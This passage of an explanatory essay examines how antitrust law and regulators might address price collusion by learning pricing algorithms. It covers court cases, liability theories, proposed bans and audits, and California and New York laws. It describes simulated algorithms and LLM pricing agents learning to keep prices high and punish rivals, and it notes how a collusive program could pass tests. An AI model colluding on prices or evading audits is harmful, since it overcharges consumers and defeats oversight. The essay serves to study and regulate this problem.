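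To describe pricing software, the judges cite a 2025 study of the repricing industry by Giacomo Calzolari and Philip Hanspach. They also cite Harrington and the OECD's 2017 work, but not the 2020 experiment, which they did not need because nobody alleged that separate programs had learned to collude on their own.

The court illustrates its ruling with an analogy from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She asked whether "a guy named Bob" could collect confidential pricing strategies from a whole market and then tell everyone what to charge. If Bob may not do it, she said, an algorithm probably may not either. Two firms are in a very different position if each uses its own algorithm, which sees only the other firm's public prices. The judges made a similar distinction when a think tank asked whether petrol stations using the same spreadsheet formulas would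 break the law. They answered that Rainmaker allegedly acted as a single decision-maker for most of the market, unlike software that firms use independently to compete.

Lower courts still disagree about competitors' use of the same pricing software. The law firm Arnold & Porter lists rulings that let claims against the rental-software companies RealPage and Yardi proceed, and a March 2026 ruling that dismissed a claim against the travel-technology company Amadeus.

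RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, is also the target of the US Justice Department's main case about pricing software. In November 2025 the company agreed to a proposed settlement under which its software would stop using competitors' non-public data to set current rents, and would train on such data only if it was at least a year old. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), another large landlord reached a proposed settlement with the Department in the third quarter of 2026. A federal court also let a group of state attorneys general continue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords.

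On September 22, 2026, Daniel Glad, the Department's acting deputy head for criminal antitrust enforcement, said firms should know what data go into a pricing tool, where its outputs go, and whether it pools competitors' non-public information or feeds that information back into pricing decisions. He also noted that *Cornish-Adebiyi* is a civil case at an early stage, whereas in a criminal case the government must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

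This is good advice for a landlord buying from RealPage. But a shop owner whose program uses only posted prices and the shop's own sales could answer all of Glad's questions innocently and still end up charging collusive prices, as the programs did in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

### Two shops with separate programs

Suppose two shops sell the same blender. Each buys a learning algorithm from a different vendor and sets it to maximise profit. Each program reads the other shop's posted price every hour. After some months, both shops charge well above the competitive price, and each program responds to any price cut by the other with a price war. The owners have never spoken, and neither vendor has seen the other shop's data.

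In the United States, a court cannot hold the shops or the vendors liable under Section 1 of the Sherman Act without an agreement. More is open to dispute in European law, starting with whether a shop is responsible for what its program does.

The European Commission said in 2017 that a firm is liable for an illegal practice even if an algorithm chose the price, because the algorithm remains under the firm's control, as an employee or outside consultant would. It said firms would remain liable even if their programs one day began bargaining with each other unprompted.

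The comparison comes from the case law on who acts for a firm. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a Latvian case in which one outside contractor had worked on the bids of competing firms, the European Court of Justice treated employees as part of their employer. It held that a firm is liable for an independent contractor's conduct only if the contractor was in fact working under the firm's direction or control, the firm knew of the anticompetitive plan and meant to contribute, or the firm could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk.

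Giacalone denies that a self-learning program can be treated as a firm's employee or commercial agent. An employee in EU law is a person who works for pay. A commercial agent's conduct counts as the firm's only if the agent follows the firm's instructions, and she argues that a program that develops its own strategy does not. She would hold a firm responsible for a simpler program that follows fixed rules, because she considers such a program a tool.

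Her argument is hard to accept in full. The shop owner chooses the goal, can limit the range of prices, and can switch the program off. Employers often give sales staff a target and let them work out how to reach it, and the staff are still considered to be under direction. The price on the blender is also the shop's own offer to its customers, whatever produced it.

But the shop's responsibility for its program's conduct does not make that conduct illegal. The shop would be just as responsible for a human manager who matched the rival's price every hour, and such matching is lawful. The employee analogy therefore helps an authority only after it has shown that the two shops took part in a concerted practice.

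In *Eturas* (2016), several Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system. Its administrator sent some of them a message proposing a technical cap on discounts at 3 percent, which an agency could exceed only by taking extra steps. The EU Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, even if it did nothing, unless it had publicly distanced itself from the plan.

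The blender shops received no message, so there was no proposal they could reject. The owners may notice that margins have risen, and may even know that pricing programs can collude, but they still would not know that the other shop had agreed to a common plan. The answer would change if a single vendor told both shops that it was advising the other and that both would benefit from following its prices, because the case would look much like *Eturas* or *Cornish-Adebiyi*.

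Vendors of pricing software are harder to hold liable. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court held a consultancy liable for helping to organise cartel meetings and monitor the cartel, although it did not sell the products concerned. A software vendor is therefore not exempt just because it does not sell the products being priced. But to be liable, it must have intended to contribute to the participants' common objectives, and it must either have known what they were doing or have been able to foresee it and accepted the risk.

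A vendor that had tested its program against competing programs, and seen them learn to punish price cuts, could hardly claim that collusion was unforeseeable, but it would still have a strong defence. The consultancy in *AC-Treuhand* served an existing cartel, whereas the two shops have no common objective for a vendor to support. The CMA's 2026 warning to providers of pricing services does not cover these vendors either, since its examples are recommendations to rivals based on each one's confidential data and help with exchanging such data. Even a vendor that supplies competing firms may escape liability. The OECD staff describe a French complaint that pricing software had helped competing car makers coordinate spare-part prices. The case ended in November 2022 with no finding of wrongdoing.

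### Proposals to extend liability

Brambilla considers three ways of assigning the blame for autonomous collusion. All of them raise difficulties, some of which she identifies herself.

Strict product liability would make the designer pay for harm from a defective program, even if the designer had taken care. The defect would be hard to identify, because a program that earns more profit after being told to maximise it has done what the firm that bought it wanted. People who bought blenders would also have to prove that the program caused the higher price, though even the engineers who built it may not understand how it set that price. A more basic problem is that under the EU's 2024 product liability directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for paying too much for a blender.

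Joint liability would hold both the designer and the deployer of an algorithm responsible. This makes sense when both influence the result, for example when the vendor picks the learning method and the shop picks the goal and the price limits. But Brambilla asks when the infringement would begin and how a court should divide the blame. In the 2020 simulations, profits rose gradually, long before the programs settled, which suggests that the starting date would often be arbitrary. Dividing the blame between the shops would also be difficult. The CMA noted in 2021 that an authority may be able to see the total harm from interacting algorithms but not what each one contributed.

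The third proposal, vicarious liability, treats the program as the deployer's employee. Brambilla suggests it for firms that build their own algorithms, but the argument applies equally to a shop that buys one, since the shop uses it to set prices. A firm can be liable for an employee who disobeyed instructions, so it would not matter how independently the program had learned. This is the most workable of the three proposals and closely matches what the Commission said in 2017. However, it cannot close the agreement gap, because an employer is liable only for conduct that is already unlawful.

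Firms will object to all of these that they cannot foresee what a program will learn. That objection is less persuasive now that the CMA has warned businesses about the risk. Still, it is much harder to predict whether a program will collude than to recognize that it might. The trained programs in the 2020 experiment coordinated badly with new partners, so a vendor's tests against copies of its own program may reveal little about how it will behave against another vendor's. A shop that later sees its margins rise also cannot be sure that collusion is the cause.

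Brambilla suggests that failing to build in limits on collusion might itself count as recklessness. That would be fair only if firms had limits they knew worked. Making liability depend on foresight would also discourage firms from testing their algorithms, because a shop that simulates its market and finds price wars has created evidence against itself, while one that runs no tests can claim it did not foresee collusion. Vicarious liability would remove the advantage of not testing, provided courts had first made the conduct unlawful, but it would also punish owners who had taken every precaution they knew of.

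## What remedies have been proposed, and would they work?

Economists have proposed banning the pricing rules that sustain collusion and testing pricing software to detect them. In principle, this would close the legal gap for collusion without an agreement, because no one would have to prove that an agreement existed. But the test requires a good model of the market and a copy of every competitor's program, and it can miss high prices that are not sustained by a threat of retaliation. California and New York have passed laws on pricing software, but these mainly target software that competitors share.

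### Harrington's ban

Courts look for communication because they cannot see how a manager would respond to a price cut. Harrington argues that when a program sets the price, an authority can run the program to see how it would respond. He proposes an outright ban on pricing algorithms that support prices above the competitive level by rewarding and punishing competitors. A firm would be liable for using one even if no employee had chosen or understood its pricing rule.

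An authority could prove its case by reading the code, or by feeding data into the program and watching its prices. Reading the code works for Q-learning, because an examiner can look up which price the program rates highest in each situation. More advanced programs use neural networks, whose code does not reveal the pricing rule, so Harrington expects most cases to depend on testing programs with data.

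It is harder to decide which rules to ban. In a toy market with only two prices, Harrington would prohibit any rule that takes account of the competitor's last price. He does not suggest this for real markets, where a firm may need competitors' prices to estimate its own demand. Instead he would judge a proposed ban by its likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(\text{program falls under the ban} \mid \text{it is collusive})}{\Pr(\text{program falls under the ban} \mid \text{it is competitive})}$$

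Suppose a ban catches 90 percent of collusive programs and 5 percent of competitive ones, so that a collusive program is 18 times as likely to be caught. If only 10 programs in 1,000 collude, testing all of them would still catch about 50 competitive programs along with 9 collusive ones. An authority would therefore need some other ground for suspicion before testing a program.

Harrington thinks a high ratio is achievable. Firms automate prices to estimate demand, find the best price, react quickly to changing conditions and tailor prices to individual customers, and none of this requires influencing what competitors charge next. Some of it hinders collusion, since random price experiments disturb coordination and competitors cannot easily monitor personalised prices. But the purposes of pricing software are easier to tell apart than the behaviour they produce. When a program cuts a firm's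 price an hour after a competitor's cut, the change may serve to punish the competitor or simply to keep the firm's own customers.

### From conversations to pricing rules

Harrington then joined Calzolari and his three co-authors to develop the idea in *Science*. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) proposes that antitrust policy target the pricing rules that algorithms learn. Algorithms collude without the conversations that investigators can find when people collude, but investigators can discover an algorithm's rules, unlike those in a person's head. High prices are visible in both cases but are poor evidence of collusion, because a court would need to know costs and demand to work out the competitive price.

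The five economists propose a three-step research programme. Researchers would first produce collusion in simulated markets that resemble real ones, where they know the competitive price and can recognise collusion by the high prices. They would then examine the programs to find which features of the pricing rules keep prices high. Finally, they would constrain the learning so that programs cannot adopt those features. Harrington's earlier version of the last step includes a check that the constraint does not distort competitive prices.

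Computer scientists already constrain algorithms in this way to prevent racial and gender bias. Harrington notes that collusion is harder to prevent because it involves several programs that respond to one another.

Calvano and colleagues name three warning signs. The first is the kind of retaliation that followed the forced price cuts. The second is price matching, where one firm follows another's price changes, although the researchers did not know whether algorithms could learn to do this. Price matching alone would be weak evidence, since two shops with the same supplier will also change their prices together. The third is a stronger response to a competitor's price cut than to a price rise. This sign may be unreliable even for the programs in the 2020 experiment, because Epivent and Lambin found that they would punish rises as well as cuts.

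Algorithms might also collude in ways no economist has thought of, so the article suggests building programs that explain their strategies in words. Language models already write out their plans, but an authority would still have to check that the program's prices follow its written plan.

The economists suggest Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act as the legal basis, as Ezrachi and Stucke had for the predictable agent. Harrington had considered whether the Commission should apply an outright ban or weigh each program's benefits against its tendency to collude, and thought the answer should depend on the research. Either way, the Commission would still have to meet the test from *Ethyl*.

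The article also cites *U.S. v. Coscia* (2017) as a precedent for outlawing programmed trading rules, but the case is not a close match. Michael Coscia had commissioned software to place orders that he meant to cancel, which Congress had already banned by statute. Nobody instructs a learning algorithm to start price wars, and no statute yet forbids algorithms from starting them.

The economists concede that the test is not ready for use, that algorithms are opaque and that courts may be unwilling to rely on such technical evidence. They also want to keep the benefits of faster pricing. In his 2021 workshop slides, *Algorithmic pricing, Artificial Intelligence and the intensity of competition*, Calzolari likewise called pricing algorithms "a source of efficiency and of concerns". He sits on the European Commission's advisory group on competition policy, according to the European University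 Institute's *Giacomo Calzolari* page.

### Testing the blender shops

Suppose an authority suspects the two blender shops, which both charge €90, of collusion. It demands copies of both pricing programs, including everything they have learned, and builds a simulated market from the shops' cost and sales records. It first checks that the copies settle near €90, as the originals did. Then it forces one program to charge €80 for an hour, after which both set their own prices again.

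If the other program drops to €78, stays low for several hours and then climbs back towards €90 along with the first, the authority has some evidence of punishment. It compares what the first shop earned from the cut with what it would have earned by staying at €90. It also tests how the programs react to a forced rise to €100, and to a fall in demand with no forced price change.

A competitive program could fail this test. Any shop may cut its price when a competitor does, and one selling the identical blender may undercut the new price. The five economists treat the gradual return to the old price as the sign of collusion, but an innocent program would also raise its price once the competitor did. Better evidence would be a price war that outlasts the forced cut, or a further cut by the program the authority had overridden, as happened in the 2020 experiment. Even that could be innocent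 if the program treated the first cut as a sign that wholesale prices had fallen.

A collusive program could also pass because, as Harrington points out, an examiner can try only a small share of the possible inputs. A program that retaliates only against larger price cuts, or only when demand is strong, would look innocent if nobody tested those conditions. The program may also have changed since the suspicious prices appeared, though Harrington hopes the features relevant to collusion stay fairly stable while it adjusts other things.

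The simulated market is another source of error. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that researchers have usually assumed that sellers change prices either all at once or strictly in turn. Real shops change them whenever they like. If timing affects what programs learn, an authority that simulates the wrong timing could find collusion that would not occur in the real market, or miss collusion that would. Testing programs without letting them learn further avoids part of this problem, but the authority still needs to know how customers would respond to prices that neither shop has charged.

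A more basic difficulty is that collusion may depend on a particular pair of programs, as it mostly did in the 2020 experiment. One shop's software might then look harmless when tested against a stand-in but collude with the competitor's actual program. An authority can solve this by seizing both programs. Harrington counts it as an advantage of his ban that managers could have their programs tested regularly, but a manager trying to obey the law cannot seize the competitor's software and may get the wrong answer without it. This makes an order to stop using a particular program easier to justify than a fine for having used it.

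Regulators could instead limit what programs can observe. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) proposes separating the information a firm needs to set good prices from the information that predictably helps it coordinate. For a blender shop these may be the same, because a competitor's last price shows both how many customers the shop is likely to lose and whether the competitor has made a price cut to punish.

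### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that a test for retaliation could miss near-monopoly prices. In their model, one seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which learns to earn on average about as much as the best single price would have earned. The other seller draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, so it never responds to the first.

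This can keep prices high, for example in a market where goods cost nothing to make, buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. The second seller sets its price at random between 0.37 and 1, so that the chance of its price exceeding *p* is 0.37/*p* for any *p* in that range below 1. The learner earns about 0.37 on average whether it charges 0.37 and always wins the sale or charges almost 1 and wins 37 percent of the time. A slight change in the distribution makes the high price more profitable. Once the learner charges almost 1, the second seller usually undercuts it and also earns about 0.37 on average. Buyers then pay about 0.74 on average, although competition would drive the price close to zero.

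A forced price cut would reveal no punishment here, because the second seller ignores its competitor and the learner is only adapting to demand. Neither seller has much reason to change, either. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, for a stricter class of learning algorithms, there is a fixed distribution of prices at which neither seller could gain by choosing a different algorithm. They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without threats.

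The computer scientist Jason Hartline (2026) disagrees in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*. He argues that collusion requires both sellers to be complicit, while in this example the learner competes and only the seller with the fixed distribution does not. He seems right that the word doesn't apply, and the economists' definition of collusion also excludes this case. But buyers pay the high price whatever it is called, and Hartline concludes that regulators would have to act against sellers who manipulate the market in this way. They would also have to act against sellers who naively fail to optimise, because the two may be hard to tell apart.

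Pricing programs can also get stuck at high prices because of how they learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, from some starting values, Q-learning programs can stay permanently at prices above the competitive level, and that random starting values lead to this with positive probability. Tests that look for punishment can miss these prices too.

### Auditing the prices

Hartline and his colleagues proposed a different audit in 2024, which looks for missed profits in a seller's pricing data. It takes all the periods in which the seller charged a particular price, and asks whether another price would have earned more in those same periods, given what competitors were charging at the time. Adding up the missed profit over all the prices used gives the calibrated regret:

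$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\,\max_{p'}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\left[\pi_t(p')-\pi_t(p)\right]$$

Here *T* is the number of periods, *p* is the price charged and π*ₜ*(*p′*) is the profit that another price *p′* would have earned in period *t*. In Harrington's bookseller example, two colluding sellers earn 4 each, but either could have earned 6 by undercutting, so each has a regret of 2. If both charge the low price, neither has any regret. The audit doesn't need to force a price cut, because colluding sellers repeatedly forgo profit, which the audit can detect. If both sellers' regret shrinks to zero, the average price converges to the competitive level.

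This audit would also catch the random seller in the example without threats, because when that seller charges 0.5 and the learner charges almost 1, the seller could have charged nearly twice as much and still made the sale.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) makes the audit usable on more programs by dropping the requirement that a seller give every possible price some chance of being chosen, which forced sellers to try prices they knew were bad. But in the experiments, a regulator that knew very little about a seller's costs could fail to detect prices above the competitive level. For example, a shop knows whether a blender costs it €50 or €80, but a regulator that doesn't know can't tell whether a price of €90 is suspicious.

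The audit also in effect tells sellers to price as though their competitors will not react, which is close to an order Breyer thought no court could sensibly give. Such an order makes more sense for software. Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes families of learning algorithms that provably reach competitive outcomes, so a regulator could require firms to use one of them. The rule would also punish some sellers who are merely incompetent, and a legislature would have to decide whether it wanted that.

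### Building compliance in, or slowing the market down

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in a March 2017 speech that firms must build pricing algorithms that cannot collude. This idea, known as compliance by design, assumes that designers know which features to leave out. Giacalone would therefore combine programming guidelines with "outcome visibility", a duty to correct anticompetitive results even when the firm has followed the guidelines. Bocconi University's *New Oligopoly* likewise suggests shifting attention from contacts between firms to the effects of algorithms on the market. But to correct its results, a firm needs to know what it should have charged, which may be as hard for the firm to work out as for a court.

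The same problem affects penalties based on price. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a simulated regulator penalised language models that set prices. The penalties took the largest share of profit when prices stayed above the competitive level and shrank as prices fell back towards it. The experimenters could calculate that level exactly because they had built the market.

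Ezrachi and Stucke have proposed an incubator in which authorities would study how algorithms come to collude, much like the first step of the *Science* programme. They have also suggested slowing down price changes so that firms cannot respond immediately to a price cut. The bookseller example shows why this might work. If the competitor responds one period later than usual, a seller that undercuts earns 6 in each of two periods before facing two periods of punishment. Its discounted total is about 15.2, compared with about 14.8 from colluding over the same four periods, so undercutting becomes more profitable. But the programs could restore collusion by learning to punish for three periods, and a limit on price changes would also delay honest price cuts.

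### Powers that need no agreement

Under Article 102 of the EU treaty, several firms can hold a dominant position collectively. In *Airtours* (2002), a merger case, the EU's lower court required that firms be able to monitor one another, that they have a way to punish departures from the common policy, and that outsiders be unable to disrupt it. Two programs that track prices and start price wars could meet the first two conditions, and their response to a forced price cut would be good evidence of the second. A competition authority would still have to prove an abuse, because dominance alone is lawful. If the only complaint is that prices are too high, it would have to show that they are unfair, which requires some idea of what a fair price is.

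Merger control can prevent markets from becoming concentrated enough for collusion. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, three patient language models kept prices much higher than four did, so a merger that leaves three sellers may deserve closer scrutiny. Merger control does nothing about markets that are already concentrated.

In June 2020, the European Commission consulted on a "New Competition Tool" that would have let it impose remedies on a market without finding that any firm had broken the law. Possible targets included concentrated markets where algorithms make prices more transparent. By December, the Commission had dropped the tool as a separate power and proposed the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms and does not deal with tacit collusion among sellers.

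Britain has had a comparable power since 2002. The CMA can investigate a whole market and order changes if a feature of that market harms competition. In 2014 its predecessor, the Competition Commission, found that the three largest cement producers were coordinating, although it had not established a cartel. It decided that one of them should sell a plant, restricted the publication of market data and banned general letters to customers announcing price rises.

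This power fits the case of the blender shops better than any other that authorities already have. The CMA could slow their price changes or order them to replace the software without proving an agreement or deciding whether a program can have intentions. But the order would apply only to the future, so customers who had already overpaid would get nothing back.

### California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt the recommended price (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16729*, 2026). An analysis prepared for the California Legislature defines such an algorithm as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices.

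If the blender shops use different programs, neither program is "common". If both happen to buy the same one, it might meet the definition, but there is still no conspiracy or coercion. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* also argues that the law does not reach coordinated pricing that looks like independent decision-making. AB 325 may still help indirectly, because it lets plaintiffs in California antitrust cases start a lawsuit without alleging facts that tend to exclude independent action. More of them could then get far enough to demand to see the software, though they would eventually have to prove an agreement.

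New York's law covers only residential rents and took effect on December 15, 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). It applies to software with a "coordinating function", which Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* describes as collecting information from multiple landlords about rents, vacancies or lease dates, analysing it and recommending terms. The law prohibits knowingly or recklessly helping landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing such software. It also treats landlords who set rents based on the software's recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, as Davis Polk's *New Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing Enacted in New York and California* explains.

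The second provision comes closer to closing the agreement gap than anything in California's law, because it treats following the recommendation as the agreement itself. It might even apply to a landlord whose own learning program reads several competitors' advertised rents, if a court decided that reading public listings counts as collecting information from those competitors, which is uncertain. A program that sets rents directly also might not be "recommending" anything.

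On September 29, 2026, federal judge Valerie Caproni blocked this provision for now by granting RealPage a preliminary injunction. She held that software recommendations are commercial speech and that the provision probably fails the First Amendment test for restricting such speech. She called it a "close call" (Devlin 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). The state's attorney general asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage opposed the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

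This reasoning would be a problem for other laws that restrict what vendors may recommend. A ban on retaliatory pricing rules might be easier to defend because it would regulate how a firm sets its own prices, not the advice it receives.
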